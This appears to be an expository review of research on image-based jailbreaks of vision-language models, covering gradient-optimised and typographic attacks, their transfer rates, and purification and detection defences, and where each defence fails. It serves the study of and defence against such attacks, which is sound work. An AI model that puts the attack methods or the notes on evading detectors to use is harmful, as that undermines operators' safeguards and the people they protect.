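# Purifying and detecting adversarial images that jailbreak vision-language models

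## How can an image jailbreak a vision-language model, and what must the attacker have?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are VLMs, as are open models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, whose weights anyone can download. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. The first chatbot jailbreaks were text, many of them role-play scenarios. In 2023 researchers showed that an image can also jailbreak a model. The attacker alters the image's pixels and sends it with a harmful request, and the model complies, though it would have refused the same request sent with an ordinary photograph.

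### From pixels to the language model

The language model inside a VLM works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. For an image, a vision encoder, often a network called CLIP, produces vectors that describe the picture's content. A connector, also called a projector or adapter, then converts those vectors into the space that the language model uses for text. The language model receives the converted image and the user's words as one sequence and writes a continuation. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023, a 224 by 224 pixel image takes up as much of that sequence as 32 tokens.

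Safety training for vision-language models has mostly used text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) traces the weakness to the connector, whose training makes an image's vectors carry the right meaning but doesn't extend the language model's refusals to harmful content in images.

Images also suit an attacker because pixel values can be changed in small steps. Someone who holds the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make a chosen output more likely. Many small steps along the gradient move the picture toward the attacker's goal, whereas a text attack has to swap whole tokens and test what happens. There are also far more possible images than texts to search. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, count about 10^362,507 possible pictures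 for MiniGPT-4's 32 token positions, against 10^128 possible texts of the same length from a dictionary of 10,000 words. Their own text attack needed roughly 12 times the computation of their image attack and did worse, though they note that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

Early-fusion models have no connector. They convert an image into discrete tokens and process them together with the text tokens. This conversion involves rounding, which blocks the gradient and so slows an attacker down, but it does not stop the attack. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation while they optimised images against Chameleon, an open early-fusion model. The images drew harmful answers to 71.3% of prompts with the approximation in place and 47.5% with the real rounding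 step restored. Without an image, the prompts drew harmful answers 2.5% of the time.

All of these are adversarial images, whose pixels someone has optimised to change a model's behaviour. A typographic image instead carries the harmful request as readable text. It contains no optimised noise, so an attacker can make one without gradients or access to the model's weights. FigStep, a method by Gong and colleagues, pairs such an image with a harmless-looking text prompt. It succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open VLMs. Neither adding random noise to the image nor scanning it for text stopped the attack.

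Purification removes an adversarial perturbation from an input before the model reads it, so it has nothing to remove from a clean picture of a sentence. It should also leave the sentence legible, because people often send photographs of documents. A detector, which labels an input as an attack or as benign, could in principle catch both kinds of attack. Developers can also train the model further to harden it, although Qi and colleagues judged the standard method too computationally demanding for models of this size.

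### Sixty-six sentences and one image

Qi and colleagues ran the founding experiment, published at AAAI in 2024. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and optimised a single image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each instruction, and read the answers themselves to judge whether the model had complied.

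They made several versions of the image, one with no limit on how much the pixels could change and the others with different perturbation budgets. The budget, written ε, is the most any pixel value may change, as a fraction of the 0 to 255 brightness scale. For example, a budget of 16/255 limits each change to about 6% of the scale.

| Input given to MiniGPT-4 with the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
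|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Surprisingly, the model also complied more often with requests for disinformation and for instructions on committing crimes, although none of the 66 sentences concerned either topic. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, a technique that adapts a frozen model to a new task by optimising only its input. In their account, the image supplies a few examples of a model that has stopped refusing, and the model generalises from them.

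As the first row shows, MiniGPT-4 already obeyed half of the instructions about violence and crime when it saw a harmless picture, so the attack targeted a model that often complied without it. A second test partly addresses the doubt this raises about the image's effect. On 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34.8% to 53.6% at ε = 16/255 and to 67.2% at 64/255. A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more thorough safety training, started at only 9.2% and reached 52.3%. An early trial of DiffPure, a purifier built on an image generator, used the same benchmark.

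Defenders may learn the most from attacks that place no limit on how much the image changes. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot only has to hide the attack from the operator's software, so they can upload an image that looks like static. Research on image classifiers, by contrast, usually assumes that the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed.

### White-box access and transfer

In the MiniGPT-4 experiments, the attackers had the model's full weights, which is called white-box access. Anyone can have this access to an open model, but a person who runs the model on their own computer will not install a filter to block their own attack. Qi and colleagues make this point about DiffPure, and it applies to detectors too. Purification and detection can therefore protect only a hosted service, whose operator handles every upload before it reaches the model. An attacker can still prepare the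 image in advance on an identical copy if the service runs an open model unchanged. If the weights are secret, the attack has to transfer, meaning that the image must work on a model it was not optimised against.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. Their white-box attacks worked every time, whether or not the underlying language model had gone through safety training. But an image that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on the others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

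Schaeffer and colleagues then made the task easier by using four VLMs that started from identical components and differed only in that three had seen additional training data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness of the others' answers, as scored by another AI model, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a single model went on training, and it disappeared when the target's connector had gone through a separate first stage of training. The score on most targets approached the maximum only when the attackers optimised the image against eight models closely related to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of "highly similar" models. Because white-box attacks had been so easy, they concluded that a robust defense should include a way to detect when an image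 is jailbreaking the model.

This seems to conflict with the transfer that Qi and colleagues had reported a year earlier. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the toxic share of outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, another open VLM, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because they reported only the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and InstructBLIP shares MiniGPT-4's language model. Toxic language is also a much lower bar than a usable answer to a harmful request.

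Schaeffer and colleagues also question a later claim of transfer by Niu and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal, and who gave no success rates for the same models without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of that paper's showcased requests to the same target model without an image, the reply was nearly identical. A transfer rate means little unless we know how the model responds to the same requests without the image.

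Rando and colleagues independently found the same failure in early-fusion models. Their images had a 0% success rate on a larger Chameleon model and a 10.0% success rate on a LLaVA model, which gave harmful answers to 8.8% of the prompts even without an attack.

Adversarial images transfer badly between models, although adversarial text often carries over from one language model to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that starts from a toy case. A network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a fixed list of weights. A second network gives the same output for every input, but its internal vectors are rotated at random. Any change to x therefore affects both outputs equally, but a change δ added to the internal vector shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w ·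 Qδ, where Q is a random rotation. For the δ that most damages the first network, the ratio of the second shift to the first averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of dimensions, or roughly 1% with 4,096 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues propose that an image acts on a VLM like a change to its internal vectors, because each connector maps pictures into the language model's space in its own way. Their experiments are consistent with this. No two of the VLMs they compared produced similar vectors after the connector. Text jailbreaks transferred between VLMs of this kind, although success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. When the researchers skipped the connector and optimised its output vectors directly, the attack transferred. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers concede, so the 1% figure is an illustration and can't be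 used to predict the result for a particular pair of models.

### Transfer since 2025

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that transferable images exist, but suspected that an unconstrained image has too much freedom to fit the quirks of the model it attacks. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, removed some of that freedom with a method called UltraBreak. It optimises one image on one open model while randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. On five other open VLMs, the average attack success rate, the share of attempts that gave the attacker the wanted output, rose from 6% with no attack to 52% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and from 41% to 71% on SafeBench, the question set that came with FigStep.

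UltraBreak also rephrases the request, which accounts for part of its success. On AdvBench, the rephrased text alone succeeded 91% of the time against one LLaVA model, leaving little for the image to add. Against three other models, the text alone succeeded between 0.4% and 10.4% of the time, and adding the image raised this to between 30% and 72%. UltraBreak made the image using a single source model, so these results contradict the general claim that image jailbreaks don't transfer to other models.

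Commercial models have resisted attack better. Cui and colleagues tested three small ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful. Average success went from 20% to 32%. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked larger models, using up to 100 different images per request. Across three benchmarks, it succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests with GPT-5, 1% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% to 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

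The same method succeeded between 28% and 92% of the time against open VLMs with a connector. Its main comparison is with an ordinary optimised attack, not with a harmless image tried a hundred times, so some of those successes might have happened without the adversarial image.

An intermediate case may be more pressing for operators, where the weights are secret but the base model is known. Many companies fine-tune an open model and offer the result as a service. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who has the original open model and knows nothing about the fine-tuning. The attack combines steering text with an image optimised to withstand small simulated changes in the vision encoder. It succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, including versions fine-tuned for safety. This agrees with the earlier finding about highly similar models,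 so keeping fine-tuned weights private gives limited protection when the base model is public.

Images that transfer better between models may also be harder to clean. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary image jailbreaks are fragile even on the model they were made for. Small changes to the pixels can disable them, and in one test, filtering out a single band of fine detail did too. Purification depends on that fragility. UltraBreak's images go through random rotation and rescaling, and they show coarse shapes that resemble letters. There is less reason to expect purification to remove those shapes along with the noise.

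## Can a diffusion model clean the image?

DiffPure, the purifier that later work builds on or is compared with, uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to estimate how much of a noisy picture is random noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this ability to remove noise to protect image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. DiffPure needs no knowledge of the attack and no change to the protected model, so an operator can place it in front of an existing VLM.

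### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first mixes random noise into the uploaded image:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · η

Here x_0 is the uploaded image and η is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. The number α_t falls from 1 toward 0 as the time step t grows. The factor √(1 − α_t) is the noise level. The image is unchanged at 0 and almost pure static close to 1. DiffPure stops adding noise partway, while the main shapes are still visible.

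The diffusion model then runs backwards from that point. At each small step, it estimates how the pixels should change to look more like the pictures in its training data. When the noise is gone, the resulting image goes to the protected model. Ideally, this image shows the same scene as the upload, with fine detail that the diffusion model has filled in. The attacker's pattern should be missing, because ordinary pictures don't contain it.

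Nie and colleagues support the first step with a proof. They treat clean and attacked images as two probability distributions and measure the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that this difference keeps shrinking as noise is added, which gradually removes the attack. But the result holds for any two sets of images, so noise also erases the difference between cats and dogs. Too much noise removes the information the diffusion model needs to restore the image.

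A second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean original. The limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise added, which is a reason to add as little as possible. Since the limit is never smaller than the perturbation, it doesn't guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the original, which has to be shown by experiment.

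On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as Nie and colleagues added more noise, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best time step depended on the kind of attack, which an operator has to choose a setting without knowing. It was 0.075, 0.1 or 0.15, or noise levels of roughly 0.25, 0.32 and 0.46 on the usual noise schedule.

According to the paper, DiffPure is too slow for real-time use because its running time grows with the diffusion time step. It also can't defend against colour corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

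Judging by the arithmetic for a single pixel, small perturbations should be the easiest to remove. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 is about 0.125. Noise level 0.5 multiplies the change by √α_t, which is about 0.87, so it shrinks to about 0.11, while the noise has a typical size of 0.5. A 64/255 change starts at about 0.5 and shrinks to about 0.43, nearly as large as the noise.

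A VLM, however, processes many pixels together. The attacker coordinates the changes so that their effects add up across the image, while random noise partly cancels out, so a pattern can survive the noise even if it is invisible in any one pixel. The calculation also doesn't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, because it compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, adds the noise there and then expands the result.

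### DiffPure against a jailbreak image

Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to purify the images that had jailbroken MiniGPT-4, then repeated the RealToxicityPrompts test. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute. With a harmless, unpurified image, the share was 34.8%.

| Perturbation budget | Not purified | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
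|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

With the right noise level, purification brought the rate of toxic outputs for every adversarial image down to about the rate for a harmless picture. About a third of outputs were still toxic, and purification could hardly lower that further, because MiniGPT-4 continues many of these prompts with toxic text whatever picture it is given.

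The diffusion model cleaned the smallest perturbation least well, contrary to the single-pixel arithmetic. Adding more noise did not always help. Level 0.75 did worse than 0.5 on all three images with a limited budget, and the lightest setting worked best at 64/255. Some of this may be chance, because there was only one attack image per budget.

Another possible explanation is that purification removed most of the attack while something else kept profanity high. The images were made from derogatory sentences about groups of people, so identity attacks in the output are the most direct sign of their effect. For the 16/255 image, purification cut identity attacks from 8.4% of outputs to between 2.7% and 4.0%, close to the 2.7% for a harmless picture. Profanity stayed near 35% at two of the three noise levels, against a baseline of 25.1%. Testing a purified harmless picture would have helped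 to test this explanation, but Qi and colleagues compared their results only with an unpurified one.

### Why noise alone can weaken a model's safeguards

Noise itself is a likely cause. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 to a harmless picture. The share of MiniGPT-4's responses that were toxic rose from 34.8% to 44.1%, although the noise was not optimised to attack the model. They saw smaller increases in two other open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, and attribute these to the lack of noisy images in the models' training.

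Wang and colleagues then ran the attack images from Qi and colleagues through DiffPure at a light setting of 50 diffusion steps (a noise level of about 0.17). The share of toxic responses was 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% for attack budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, almost the same as for the harmless picture with random noise. Identity attacks returned to their normal rate. They conclude that light purification turns the attacker's pattern into something like Gaussian noise, which the model still handles badly.

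They support this by examining the pixel-by-pixel difference between the purified image and the original. Their test for "Gaussian-like" is loose because it accepts a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of up to 6, while a true Gaussian has 3. The matching toxicity rates are better evidence.

Stronger purification, with 100 or 150 steps, brought the 16/255 image down to about 38% but left the other two between 42% and 44%. Purification worked best on the smallest perturbation in this test, whereas Qi and colleagues found the reverse on the same attack. The two teams used different diffusion models, and the one in this test added noise directly to the pixels. The choice of diffusion model evidently matters as well as the noise level, and neither result is enough to show whether smaller or larger perturbations are generally easier to clean.

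Wang and colleagues built DiffPure-VLM on this finding. It combines purification with extra training that makes the VLM more robust to the leftover noise. The training set has 4,467 ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful, and 2,000 safety examples, some of which pair a harmful request with an unrelated photograph. During training, each image has a 70% chance of having random noise added. Training mainly adjusts the vision encoder and takes about three hours on one GPU.

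The table shows toxic shares on RealToxicityPrompts after this training, with an attack budget of 32/255.

| Model after extra training | Harmless image | Attack image | Attack image after 150 purification steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 11.9% |

Training alone didn't stop the attack (middle column), but adding purification did. The low figures for MiniGPT-4 are largely due to the training, which cut its toxic share on a harmless image from 34.8% to 16.0% without any purification. Against the stronger 64/255 attack, MiniGPT-4's toxic share was 30.3% with 50 purification steps and 10.6% with 100. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 steps as a compromise between speed and protection.

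DiffPure-VLM has therefore been tested on real jailbreak images, but only by counting toxic continuations. Its effect on performance for ordinary users is only partly known. On MM-Vet, a general test of answering questions about images, the extra training lowered InternVL2's score from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA's from 33.0 to 30.3, and left MiniGPT-4's almost unchanged. Those scores are for unpurified images. Purification would degrade performance further, because DiffPure-VLM has to shrink each image to 256 by 256 pixels for the diffusion model and then enlarge it again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce artifacts.

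### Adding less noise, or training on attacks

DiffPure applies the same amount of noise to every image, so it will overclean some and underclean others. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which chooses the amount for each image. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps, and after each step it uses a CLIP vision encoder to convert the image into a vector. Once two successive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means that they point in the same direction), it stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model to clean the image. The idea is that an attack stops affecting the encoder at about the point where a little more noise no longer changes the encoder's output much.

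To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They also proved that enough noise restores an attacked image's original label, provided that the classifier would still recognise the clean image under the same noise. This proof only loosely supports using noise against jailbreaks, because it covers a choice between fixed labels and a jailbreak has no correct label to restore.

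Most of their experiments concern attacks that make a model describe a picture wrongly. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 for agreement with human captions. An attack with a budget of only 4/255 cut this to 3.1. Purification restored it to 105.0 with DiffPure and 116.9 with DiffCAP, while a trainable form of JPEG compression restored it to 77.2. At 16/255, the score was 5.0 with compression, 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP. Diffusion can therefore handle perturbations that defeat compression, but it is much slower. DiffPure took about 2.3 seconds per image and DiffCAP about 1.1, compared with a hundredth of a second for compression.

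The jailbreak evidence for DiffCAP is one small test in an appendix. Fu and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 using the method of Qi and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and sent it 40 harmful requests. The model gave 16 policy-violating answers with a clean image, 24 with the attack image and 14 after purification. The category counts for the attack image add up to 27, not 24, so at least one figure is wrong. Purification plausibly weakens the attack, but 40 requests are too few to show whether any of its effect remained. Fu and colleagues write that benchmarking against jailbreaks "falls outside the scope of this work".

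They also set a minimum amount of noise in advance for attack budgets above 4/255. An operator can't see an attacker's budget, so a deployed version would have to apply that minimum to every upload.

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, instead trained the diffusion model on examples of attacks. They started with InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and gave it pairs of attacked and clean images with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. A separate language model adds a protective phrase before the user's question.

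Their experiments cover captions and answers to questions about pictures. They mention jailbreaks as a threat but didn't test any. Several of the attacks were designed to force a caption the attacker chose, and these succeeded 74% to 100% of the time. DiffPure and CoDefend both cut that success rate to zero, so they differ in how much of the picture they preserve.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the purifier on a single attack and tested it against a different one on BLIP, an older open VLM. BLIP answered 53.5% of questions correctly with no defense, 74.8% with DiffPure and 89.0% with the new purifier. Adding the protective phrase lowered the new purifier's score to 82.7%. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure did slightly better than the new purifier, with 76.8% compared to 74.8%. Training on attacks can evidently help against unfamiliar ones, but all of these attacks were designed to produce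 wrong descriptions. It is still unknown whether the training would help against jailbreak images, particularly those with no limit on their pixel changes.

### The cost to ordinary images and to text

An operator would have to purify every upload, and nearly all of them will be harmless. The clean-image results from Fu and colleagues are therefore at least as important as those under attack. These are their scores for LLaVA-1.5 on images that nobody had attacked:

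| Task | No purification | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 77.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 74.5% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Questions about text in photographs, TextVQA | 37.1% | 20.9% | 28.3% |

DiffCAP does less damage than DiffPure on every task. Zhu and colleagues report a similar advantage for CoDefend. It lowered a score of how well LLaVA's captions matched clean pictures from 95.1 to 91.1, while DiffPure lowered it to 79.5. But they ran DiffPure at its standard ImageNet setting, and a lighter one might have narrowed the gap.

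Purification reduces accuracy by far the most on questions about text in images. LLaVA lost more than two-fifths of its correct answers to these questions after DiffPure, and almost a quarter after DiffCAP. When Fu and colleagues attacked the same images at 4/255, accuracy after DiffPure was 22.2%, about the same as on clean images that had been purified. DiffPure had removed the attack's effect, but it had also blurred or redrawn the small letters that the questions were about.

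TextVQA also indirectly measures how purification would affect typographic images. In principle, the text should remain legible. Black letters and a white background differ by 2 on the scale from −1 to 1, and at noise level 0.5 the difference is still about 1.7, more than three times the typical noise. Each stroke also covers many pixels, and written words are ordinary picture content that a good purifier is meant to preserve.

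The TextVQA losses show that purification makes some text unreadable. But TextVQA's questions are about signs and labels in everyday photographs, where the lettering can be small, while an attacker can write in large type on a blank background. Random noise alone had already failed to stop FigStep. An operator could raise the noise level until even large letters became illegible, but the model would then be unable to read users' receipts, forms or screenshots.

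## Can a detector recognise the image as an attack?

A detector leaves the image unchanged and decides only whether the model should answer, so it can't make a user's receipt unreadable. It can still miss attacks or block harmless uploads. JailGuard, a detector included in several later benchmarks, relies on the same fragility of adversarial images as purification does.

### How JailGuard works

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the premise that attacks break more easily than ordinary inputs. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a slight blur, and the model describes it in much the same way. If the same blur disables an attack, the model refuses or writes about something else. JailGuard therefore edits the input several times and checks whether the answers change. The results below come from the journal version, published in 2025.

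By default, JailGuard makes eight variants of an image. It makes each variant with one of three random edits, called mutators: a blur (chosen with 45% probability), a rotation of up to 180 degrees (34%), or posterization (21%), which reduces the number of colour levels. The protected model then answers the user's request once for each variant.

JailGuard turns each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. It computes the cosine similarity S_ij between every pair of answers i and j, and arranges the results in a table with one row per answer. It then divides each row by its sum:

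Q_i(k) = S_ik / (S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_iN)

Each row now adds up to 1, like a probability distribution, and shows how similar answer i is to each of the N answers. JailGuard compares every pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · ln(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

JailGuard flags the input if any of these values reaches 0.025. It also flags any input whose answers all contain refusal phrases, since eight refusals would resemble one another and produce a low divergence.

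Suppose there are only three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.98, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The first row of the similarity matrix is (1, 0.98, 0.6), and dividing it by its sum gives (0.388, 0.380, 0.233). The third row, (0.6, 0.6, 1), becomes (0.273, 0.273, 0.455). The divergence between them is about 0.11 in one direction and 0.12 in the other, so JailGuard flags the input. If every pair of answers had a similarity of 0.95, the largest divergence would be about 0.001 and the input would pass.

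A single odd answer changes the divergence less when there are eight answers than when there are fewer. If seven answers have a similarity of 0.98 to one another and the eighth has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them, the divergence is between 0.05 and 0.06. That is still high enough to flag the input, but the input would pass if the eighth answer's similarity to the others were above about 0.72.

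Apart from checking for refusals, this calculation does not assess what the answers say. An attack that survives all eight edits passes because it produces eight similar harmful answers, and a harmless request with many good answers may be flagged.

### The test on MiniGPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 1,000 inputs. They were 200 adversarial images made with Qi and colleagues' method, 200 typographic images, half on blank backgrounds and half on generated pictures, and 600 harmless inputs from the training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model.

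In the table, precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks the detector flagged. The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged, can be calculated from the other figures. Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO asks the VLM itself whether the input is harmful.

| Defense | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
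|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 61.5% | 60.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| ECSO | 70.7% | 82.4% | 34.0% | 4.8% |
| JailGuard, greyscale edits only | 81.1% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 16.0% |
| JailGuard, default mix | 82.9% | 74.0% | 88.25% | 20.7% |

JailGuard caught 353 of the 400 attacks, while ECSO, the best baseline, caught 136. JailGuard's precision was 74.0%, which implies about 124 false alarms, or 21% of the 600 harmless inputs. ECSO raised only 29. Part of JailGuard's advantage therefore comes from flagging far more inputs of both kinds, and the comparison doesn't show how many attacks each would catch at the same false positive rate.

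Attacks made up 40% of the test set, but they would be much rarer on a public service. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, then out of a million uploads JailGuard would catch about 880 of the 1,000 attacks and also flag about 206,000 harmless images. Only about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Even with a false positive rate of 1% and the same recall, only about 8% would be correct. An operator could send flagged uploads to a second check, but refusing all of them would reject about a fifth of ordinary users' images.

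The scores may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of mutators using 70% of their data, then reported results for the whole set, so most of the test inputs had already influenced the settings. Some of the harmless inputs came from MiniGPT-4's training data, and the model may respond more consistently to these than to unfamiliar pictures. Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators retune the settings for their own model.

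Open-ended requests were a major cause of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' example is a request for names for a friendly Telegram group, which can produce a completely different list each time. They attribute most of the remaining errors to unlucky random draws of mutators, and calculate that accuracy on images would reach 98.2% if JailGuard always drew a mutator that classified the input correctly. But JailGuard couldn't choose mutators that way without already knowing whether the input was an attack.

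### The cost of eight queries

The model must answer eight variants before answering the user, so an accepted upload requires nine answers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that detection takes one to two seconds if the operator runs all the variants at the same time. On MiniGPT-4, this would need about 4 GB of extra memory, a quarter of what the model itself uses. For text prompts, they estimate that detection costs about one cent per prompt on GPT-3.5, an older commercial model.

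Using fewer variants saves money but misses more attacks. In a smaller test with 200 image inputs, recall rose from 60% with two variants to 100% with 32. For most mutators, accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 variants, because each additional variant is another chance for a harmless input to produce an odd answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six when resources are limited.

### Other signs of an attack

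CIDER, a detector from 2024, checks whether removing noise from an image weakens its match with the user's text. As *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it, an encoder measures the match before and after a diffusion model removes the noise, and CIDER flags the input if the match drops by more than a set amount. An image optimised to produce harmful content should carry some of that content in its noise, so it should match a harmful request less well after cleaning.

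CIDER has little to detect if the image contains no optimised noise. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on jailbreaks that hide a request in encoded form and present it as an image. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, CIDER caught 1.0% of the attacks. It caught half of them only when it also blocked half of the harmless inputs, which is no better than chance.

A detector can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A jailbreak may prevent a refusal in the output while leaving traces of one in earlier layers of the network. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for these traces before the model writes anything. At each layer, it converts the activations at the end of the input into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. It then measures how closely those scores align with a list of about 20 words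 linked to refusal or danger, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". Jiang and colleagues used only six harmful and six harmless prompts to find the most informative layers.

HiddenDetect needs a single pass through the model and no additional training, but it requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't use it, but could use JailGuard, which needs only the model's answers.

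The approach that needs the least computation examines the image without running the VLM. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, repeatedly divide a picture into two regions and compare their entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. A large gap suggests that someone has attached text or a generated picture to part of the image. The method targets such composites, and the researchers acknowledge that many techniques can bypass it. An adversarial image that looks like static from edge to edge would probably go undetected, because both regions would be equally varied.

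### JailGuard in other researchers' tests

Weng and colleagues, who had no part in developing JailGuard, tested it on six open VLMs with 200 harmful requests, using only the rotation mutator. The table shows the share of inputs each detector flagged when the image was adversarial with a budget of 16/255. It also shows the models' scores on MM-Vet, the general test of image questions, with and without each detector. The models refused any MM-Vet question that a detector flagged, so false alarms lowered the score.

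| Model | Attacks flagged by JailGuard | MM-Vet, no detector | MM-Vet, JailGuard | MM-Vet, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0% | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64.0% | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 76.5% | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 24.0% | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 69.5% | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 48.0% | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 |

These detection rates are well below the 88% that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the two tests measured different things. Weng and colleagues optimised the images on one model and used them against another, where they had little effect. On average, the models complied with 36.5% of the harmful requests when shown the adversarial image and 39.9% when shown a blank one. If a model would have complied anyway, damaging the image's pattern shouldn't change its answer, so JailGuard has no inconsistency to detect.

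JailGuard lowered the two MiniGPT-4 models' MM-Vet scores by at least three-quarters, even though it had been tuned for that model family. Rotation is a harsh edit for questions about text or position, and the default mix of edits might do less damage. But a false positive rate of 21% would not explain a loss this large, so the rate on these questions was probably much higher.

In MMJ-Bench's tests, CIDER stopped more harmful answers than JailGuard. It cut compliance with the 16/255 image from 36.5% to 4.3%, while JailGuard cut it to 24.1%. But two of MMJ-Bench's researchers also developed CIDER, and a later comparison by a different team contradicts the result.

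In that comparison, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors against its own, LoD, which also reads activations. The table shows the share of adversarial images, made with Qi and colleagues' method, that each detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Seconds per input |
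|---|---|---|---|---|
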